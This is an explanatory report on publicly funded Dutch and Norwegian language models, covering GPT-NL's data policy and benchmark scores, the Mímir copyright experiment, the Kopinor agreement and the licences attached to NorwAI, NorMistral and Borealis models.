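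TNO therefore added technical measures to stop people from extracting the licensed text. An output filter requires controlled access to the weights because anyone who runs the model can switch it off, but the effect of a training method, like the Goldfish loss in Apertus, stays in the weights when they are shared. Pilot customers already run GPT-NL on their own servers, so the publishers have to rely on contracts as well as technology.

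TNO could also have trained a second version on the public corpus alone, without the newspapers, and released it to everyone. This would have required another training run and excluded much of the Dutch text. Other developers can still train such a model, since the corpus is public.

### A large model with little text

GPT-NL has 26 billion parameters, about three times as many as the smaller Apertus. The team trained it on 88 GPUs of Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, according to slides from GPT-NL (2026). The slides name Meta's Llama 3 as the basis of its design, while *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) names Google's Gemma 3. The team borrowed only the design and trained the weights from scratch, to avoid inheriting text of unclear origin from another model.

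Between June and December 2025, the model was trained on the 540 billion tokens three times. A short final phase brought the total to 1.9 trillion. When the project mentions a dataset of nearly two trillion tokens, the figure includes these repetitions. Saskia Lensink, its product manager, used that figure in a talk covered by IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). Apertus was trained on about eight times as many tokens in total.

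Dutch made up only about a tenth of the text. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the project at the NFI until September 2025, estimates that this was less than 55 billion tokens. He points out that HPLT, a single EU-funded web collection, has more than 150 billion tokens of Dutch. Because of the data policy, GPT-NL did not use it.

### The benchmark results

Outsiders cannot download GPT-NL to test it, so the public evidence on its quality consists mostly of TNO's own figures. TNO included some scores in a technical document in late 2025, with little publicity. In June 2026 Rijgersberg compared them with the scores of three other models. Two of these, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, date from 2023 or earlier and had been the project's reference points. The third was the newer Mistral Small 3.2, from France. On each of four Dutch tests, at least two of the three models scored higher than GPT-NL, which means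 it scored below at least one of its reference models every time.

Keller then added the 8-billion-parameter base version of Apertus, which did better than GPT-NL on all four tests, as Open Future reported:

| Dutch test | GPT-NL 26B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU-nl) | barely above random guessing | 41.46 |
| Summarisation (WikiLingua-nl) | about 61, the practical minimum | above the minimum |
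| Reading comprehension (SQuAD-nl) | lower | clearly higher |
| Recognising grammatical sentences (ScaLA-nl) | lower | clearly higher |

The two tests use different scales. On the knowledge test, random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 100, so Apertus's 41.46 is a large lead. That score is roughly level with GPT-3.5's. The summarisation score measures how similar a summary is to a reference text, and even a small model that summarises Dutch badly gets around 61.

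The GPT-NL scores date from before instruction tuning and may have improved since. Rijgersberg expects such tuning to help a little but rarely to change benchmark results dramatically. The lack of tuning also doesn't explain the gap with Apertus, because Keller used the Swiss model's base version, which had not been instruction-tuned either.

Keller concludes that the refusal to use lawfully available text holds GPT-NL back. He concedes that this was not a controlled experiment, since Apertus had a larger and differently composed corpus and the models differ in other ways. Keller notes that size alone cannot explain Apertus's better results, since it is the smaller model, but the Swiss used more computing power to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for training by multiplying parameters by tokens. For Apertus that is 8 billion times 15 trillion, about 2.4 times as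 much as GPT-NL's 26 billion times 1.9 trillion. Some of the gap may therefore come from the Dutch project's small budget.

Still, the data policy probably explains a good part of it, especially for factual knowledge. A model can hardly learn facts that are missing from its training text, and GPT-NL was trained without Wikipedia and most of the web. The policy also explains why the team had to train the model on the same text three times. To separate the effects of data and computing budget, someone would have to train the same model twice on the same budget, once with the web text and once without.

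The comparison does show that a developer can respect opt-outs and still build a better Dutch model than GPT-NL was at that stage. This weakens any claim that copyright law made GPT-NL's restrictions necessary. The restrictions result from a more generous deal for rights holders, who have so far gained little from it. Keller expects their half of the revenue to be "50% of next to nothing" unless the model becomes competitive.

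### The project's position and the pilots

TNO does not appear to have answered Rijgersberg or Keller directly. In September 2026 the team told Privacy First that it does not aim to compete with the largest international models, and that GPT-NL's strength is in specialised uses for organisations that want control over their data. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't quite answer the criticism, because neither Llama 2 7B nor the smaller Apertus was ever among the largest models.

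Lensink had said in February that GPT-NL already summarised better than older models such as GPT-3. Both her claim and Rijgersberg's results could be true, because GPT-3 is weaker than GPT-3.5 and the tests may have differed. In April, according to IO+, she said the model did well at summarising, and at answering questions when it was given documents with the relevant information. She said it still needed work on simplifying texts and could struggle without clear input. The poor knowledge score matters less if customers mostly supply the facts themselves.

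The pilots can test this more directly than the benchmarks. Five began in February 2026, and in three of them TNO and its partners try the model on public services:

- Gem, a chatbot that nearly thirty municipalities use and that held almost 70,000 conversations in 2024
- HIP, an assistant that helps civil servants write letters in plain language
- a digital assistant that answers questions from the government's website

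The Ministry of the Interior pays for these three. Testers are comparing GPT-NL with the model now in use for HIP and the website assistant. The NFI is training GPT-NL further to sort forensic evidence, and TNO is trying it on confidential documents that its staff may not put into Microsoft's Copilot. None of the first five customers came from the open market, so their participation is weak evidence of whether companies will pay. Keller wrote that, as of June, nobody with access had described the model's performance on the record.

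On 10 November 2026, TNO announced that it and DPG Media were testing GPT-NL in the newsroom to find out whether a Dutch model can support journalists without compromising their tone of voice, journalistic standards or editorial autonomy. DPG Media's editors are well placed to judge the model's Dutch. The company also belongs to the association that supplied the news archives, so it stands to gain if GPT-NL sells.

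## Norway's models and their different licences

The Norwegian government pays newspapers a fixed yearly sum for their text, so the National Library can give away the models it trains on their articles. TNO can't easily do the same because of the revenue share in the Netherlands. Three Norwegian institutions, including the library, release publicly funded models, and each sets its own terms. NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim, gives its models to approved applicants from the Nordic countries. The University of Oslo uses a standard open-source licence with no added restrictions. The library allows commercial use of its newspaper-trained models but bans a few uses that could hurt the newspapers.

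### NTNU's Nordic licence

NorwAI, a research centre at NTNU funded partly by the Research Council of Norway, has released models since 2023. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a training corpus that has grown to 88 billion tokens. Most of it is web text and material from the National Library, but nearly 6 billion tokens come from media partners such as the publisher Schibsted and the public broadcaster NRK.

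Under NTNU's *NorLLM License*, only organisations based in the Nordic countries may use the models without special consent. They pay nothing, but may use the models only for their own purposes. They may not resell them or use them in ways that could harm health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights. Students at Nordic universities can also apply. The same terms still applied to NorwAI's 24-billion-parameter reasoning model in July 2026. Applicants had to give a work or student email address and wait a day or two for a decision.

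It is unclear which commercial uses of these models are allowed. NTNU intended the 2024 models for "both commercial and research use", whereas Gulla and colleagues offer the whole family for "research and experimental use". The licence has no research-only clause. A Norwegian bank could presumably run an internal assistant on one of the models, but a software company that sold a chatbot built on one would risk breaking the ban on resale.

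NorwAI argues on its access page, *NorLLM*, that Norway needs control over its own language models, built on Norwegian data and values. That is a reason to train the models, but it doesn't explain why a Dutch or Canadian university can't have a copy. Gulla and colleagues say only that the terms fit the project's goal of open access for the Nordic region.

Copyright may be the real reason, although NorwAI does not give it. The media partners shared their text under agreements. In April 2025 the centre's director admitted that the training data of the published models contained more copyrighted content than he had hoped (Gulla, in *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond*). He planned a new model with a clean dataset and more text from media companies. For the reasoning model, released later that year, NorwAI replaced its older library material, more than doubled the text from its partners,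 and kept the Nordic licence.

### The University of Oslo's NorMistral

Erik Velldal, a professor in the university's language technology group, called it "an important principle that we create models that are free of restrictions". Aakre (2024) reported his reasons in *Big steps towards a Norwegian answer to ChatGPT*, when the group released three models with 7 billion parameters each. Velldal expected language models to become basic infrastructure for research, industry and public administration, and thought such infrastructure should be transparent and built on openly available resources. He also pointed out that people who work with health data need to control where the data is processed, which they can do by running a model on their own machines.

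A Norwegian hospital could run NorwAI's models locally too, so it wouldn't need a model with an unrestricted licence. The licence matters more to companies that sell products and to users outside the Nordic countries.

The university releases its NorMistral models under Apache 2.0. On the page for the newest one, NORA.LLM's *normistral-11b-thinking*, the developers say they chose this licence to show that they place no additional constraints on the weights, and that they do not own the training data. The licence therefore sets out what the university allows but cannot resolve a claim by someone whose text is in the corpus.

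NorMistral is less open than Apertus in one respect, because it builds on a model whose training data outsiders cannot check. The group started its 11-billion-parameter base model from the weights of Mistral-Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral, and continued training on 250 billion tokens of Scandinavian, Sámi and English text and code (NORA.LLM's *normistral-11b-warm*). The university has published the data for the later stages of training and promised the code (NORA.LLM's *normistral-11b-thinking-gguf*).

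The lack of publishers' text does not seem to have hurt NorMistral much. On NorEval, a collection of Norwegian tests, one of NorwAI's 7-billion-parameter models scored 45.5 overall, and the best comparable NorMistral scored 43.6. The 11-billion-parameter NorMistral beat every other model in the comparison, though its size gave it an advantage.

### The Mímir experiment

In November 2023, organisations of Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation from the government for the use of their works in AI training. The Ministry of Culture and Equality wanted evidence before it designed a payment scheme, so it asked the National Library to measure how much a Norwegian model improves when trained on copyrighted text. The library worked with the University of Oslo and NorwAI, and they had six months to complete the work, according to the National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024).

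The team compiled a base corpus of 40 billion words and an extended corpus of 82 billion. The base corpus contained web pages, government reports, program code, out-of-copyright books and newspapers, and some newspapers that the library could already use for language technology. The extended corpus included 26 billion words from copyrighted books and newspapers. Much of the remaining increase was foreign-language text, which the team added to keep the languages in proportion.

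de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe how the team trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each:

1. It trained two models from scratch, one on each corpus, and two more that started from the weights of Mistral 7B. All four got the same amount of training.
2. It made nine copies of the model trained from scratch on the base corpus and trained each copy further on a different selection of copyrighted text.
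3. It instruction-tuned the first four models on about 5,000 examples written by research assistants.

The team then tested the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, including translation, summarisation and general knowledge. These are some of the average changes compared with the base model trained from scratch:

| Copyrighted text in training | Change in score |
|---|---|
| All books and newspapers (extended corpus) | +6.73% |
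| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced almost all of the gain. However, every row except the first compares a model that had 10,000 extra training steps with one that had none. De la Rosa and colleagues mention no control model given the same extra steps on ordinary text, so part of the gain could come from longer training.

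The fiction result is weak evidence that novels are useless for training. The fiction collection was small, so it was repeated more than five times during training, compared with about twice for newspapers. The team also had no good tests of creative writing. The model with extra fiction produced the most varied text but the worst grammar and punctuation, which the team called the "Jon Fosse paradox" after the Norwegian Nobel laureate.

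For models that started from Mistral's weights, the difference between the two corpora was very small, and the team did not test whether it was statistically significant. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B may already have had so much training that more text made little difference, or that its original data may have included similar material. Instruction tuning also narrowed the gap between the corpora. These results matter for the payment scheme because the library later built its own models on Google's weights.

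The experiment also affected what the team could release. The team had promised not to publish the models trained on the extended corpus, but it had planned to share the base corpus and the models trained on it. When the rights holders saw the results, some of them demanded a new interpretation of the older agreements covering newspapers in the base corpus. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which performed as well as the originals. It released these under a permissive licence.

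### The agreement with Kopinor

On 19 December 2025 the library signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses the copying of published works on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. In their *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, the parties write that Mímir established the "substantial value" of copyrighted text as training data. They do not mention that the effect was small in models that started from existing weights.

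The library may train on newspaper text that is at least a year old. The agreement excludes books, magazines, the specialised press and all pictures. The library pays NOK 45 million a year for this access, roughly €4 million, adjusted for inflation from 2027. A little over three years of payments would equal the Dutch ministry's original pledge for the whole of GPT-NL. The first payment was ready for distribution to the newspapers by late 2026, according to *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026), an announcement by MBL, the Norwegian media companies' association.

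The other main terms are:

- The library may not share the corpus with third parties. A company that wants the text needs permission from the rights holders, after which the library can help deliver it.
- Norwegian universities can train research models on the newspapers where the library has a legal right to share them. They must release those models under the library's licence.
- The library has to release its own models under a licence attached to the agreement.
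- It must actively look for breaches of that licence, send written warnings and end the licence of anyone who ignores them.
- Publishers can withdraw their work from future training. Every three months they can also update a list of articles for the library to delete from the corpus, for example because of defamation or privacy.
- Either side can end the agreement from 2028 at the earliest. Models that the library has already released stay available.

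The last term protects users, because a municipality that builds a service on one of the models doesn't have to replace it if the library and the publishers disagree over payment. The Norwegian publishers accepted that their text stays in released models after the payments stop, without the safeguards that TNO plans for departing publishers. They still have some bargaining power, because a model without new articles gradually goes out of date.

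The fixed payment also moves the commercial risk from the newspapers to the state. Norwegian publishers get their money even if nobody uses the models, and the library does not need to charge for them. But Parliament has to keep funding the payments, whereas a successful GPT-NL could in principle cover its own costs.

The rule for universities could make Norwegian licences more alike. If the University of Oslo trained a future NorMistral on the licensed newspapers, it could not release that model under plain Apache 2.0.

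### The NB-License

The licence that came out of this agreement, the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), gives anyone in the world the right to use, change, share and sell the models without paying. It adds four conditions to the text of Apache 2.0:

- Users must follow the law.
- They may not use the model to recreate its training data intentionally.
- They may not advertise their products with the names of the library, the newspapers or the authors without permission.
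- They may not offer the public a service whose main purpose is to summarise, copy or otherwise replace the licensed newspapers, unless they have an agreement with the rights holders.

On its licence page, the National Library of Norway says the model licence is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, because it restricts use. It names the second and fourth conditions as the most important. It still considers the licence friendly to business, which seems fair. An online shop could build a customer service chatbot on the model and sell the software to other shops, as long as it passed on the conditions.

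The ban on replacement services addresses a real danger to the newspapers, but it treats their competitors unequally. A new company is not allowed to use the model for an app that summarises the licensed newspapers each morning. The agreement exempts the publishers it covers from the ban, provided they have not withdrawn their work. Schibsted could therefore build the same app if it takes part. A publisher that withdraws loses the exemption and future training fees.

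The National Library of Norway justifies the ban on recreating training data in its *FAQ on the model license* (2026) by citing the risk of extraction attacks, in which someone gets a model to repeat text it has memorised. But researchers have to attempt extraction to find out how much a model has memorised, as the Swiss team did with Apertus. An independent researcher who tried this on a model under the NB-License would break the licence as worded. Universities have an exception, because the agreement lets the library share models for internal research without the licence terms, but journalists and campaign groups do not.

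The licence will also be hard to enforce. The library can notice a public news service that copies newspapers, but it may struggle to prove which model the service runs on. It is even less likely to discover that someone has extracted articles on a private computer.

### Borealis with and without newspaper tasks

The library released its first models under the new licence on 26 May 2026. They belong to the Borealis family, which comes in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The National Library of Norway (2026) built all of them on Google's Gemma 3 and tuned them to carry out requests in Norwegian and English.

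Each model size has a full version and an open version. Their training data differs only in that the full version's includes about 10,000 tasks made from licensed newspaper articles, in which the model had to write a headline or an opening paragraph. The library published the instruction data for the open version but not the newspaper tasks.

This is a cleaner comparison than most in Mímir, because the library changed little else. The full models scored slightly better on some measures. The result is only weak evidence about the value of newspaper archives, though, because a model learns hardly any facts from 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and openings. The library expected larger differences only after proper pre-training on the articles.

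The name "open" is also misleading because the model comes under Google's Gemma licence, which isn't open source either. "Open" here means that the model contains no material from the newspaper agreement. Google's terms for Gemma 3 forbid many uses, including spreading misinformation and making automated decisions about people's employment, health care or welfare benefits. Anyone who shares the model must pass on these restrictions, and Google reserves the right to restrict use that it believes breaks them.

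Google's list affects far more ordinary work than the library's four conditions do. A welfare office, for example, could hardly let the open version decide on benefit claims. Choosing the full version would not help, because it has all of Google's restrictions as well as the library's. The library explains in its FAQ that users of a model built on someone else's weights must follow both licences.

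The full Borealis models may also have a light access gate like that of Apertus 1.5. The page for one of them, *borealis-1b*, from the library's AI lab (NbAiLab), carried a notice that Hugging Face uses for gated models. A gate could help the library look for breaches, as it has promised to do.

### The August 2026 models

On 10 August the library launched Borealis 2.0, using newspaper text in both pre-training and later tuning. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reported that the government wants models that perform better in modern Norwegian, respect copyright and can be used freely by public bodies and companies. Two ministers attended the launch. They said the project is as much language policy as technology policy and must not come at the expense of rights holders, according to the summary in Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it*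 (2026). Sigma2 runs the national supercomputers on which the library trained the models.

Some of the publicity overstated how new the models were. Urke (2026), in *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser*, described them as the first free models developed in Norway for Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, although the University of Oslo had released free models two years earlier. Nor were they the first trained on Norwegian news, as NorwAI had used Schibsted articles since 2023. MBL's *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026) is more accurate in praising Norway for making models freely available after training them on licensed copyrighted text.

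NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, dated 21 August, is a 26-billion-parameter model based on Google's newer Gemma 4. The library continued its pre-training on a corpus of 36 billion words, of which 3.5 billion came from the newspapers. It repeated the text in smaller languages, which raised the corpus total to 47.6 billion words and the newspaper total to 6.4 billion.

The newspapers are especially important for Nynorsk, the less common written form. They supplied 318 million of the 1.1 billion Nynorsk words, and the library used this text ten times. That is more than a quarter of the Nynorsk words, compared with about 13 per cent in Bokmål. Any improvement the agreement has made to the models should be easiest to find in Nynorsk.

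NbAiLab describes the preview as an experiment of pre-release quality and gives no test scores for it, so it is too early to say whether pre-training on newspapers brought the larger gains that the library had expected in May. The best comparison would be a second model trained in the same way without the newspapers, like the open versions used for comparison on the headline tasks. Mímir suggests that the difference could be modest, because this model also starts from weights that had already been trained extensively.

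About four-fifths of the words in the corpus, before repetition, come from collections of web pages and PDF files. Newspapers receive payment for their archives under the Kopinor agreement, but bloggers whose text the library took from those collections receive nothing. Paul Keller objected to the Dutch agreement for the same reason.

The library's models also depend on Google. The library estimated that tuning the first Borealis took about 0.015 per cent of the computing power Google had needed to train the largest Gemma 3. In the commentary *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* ("Norway paid for the text, but the base model is Google's"), Nygård-Hansen (2026) welcomes Borealis 2.0 as a step towards Norwegian control but thinks the country is still far from real digital sovereignty.

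This dependence is a practical choice, since Mímir's best models also started from foreign weights, but it fits less well with the agreement's stated purpose. The library and Kopinor open their contract by describing generative AI from the global technology giants as "largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works". A later clause, however, leaves aside any training the base models had before the library obtained them. The newspapers have been paid for the library's use of their articles, but the agreement does not settle whether Google had already used them.
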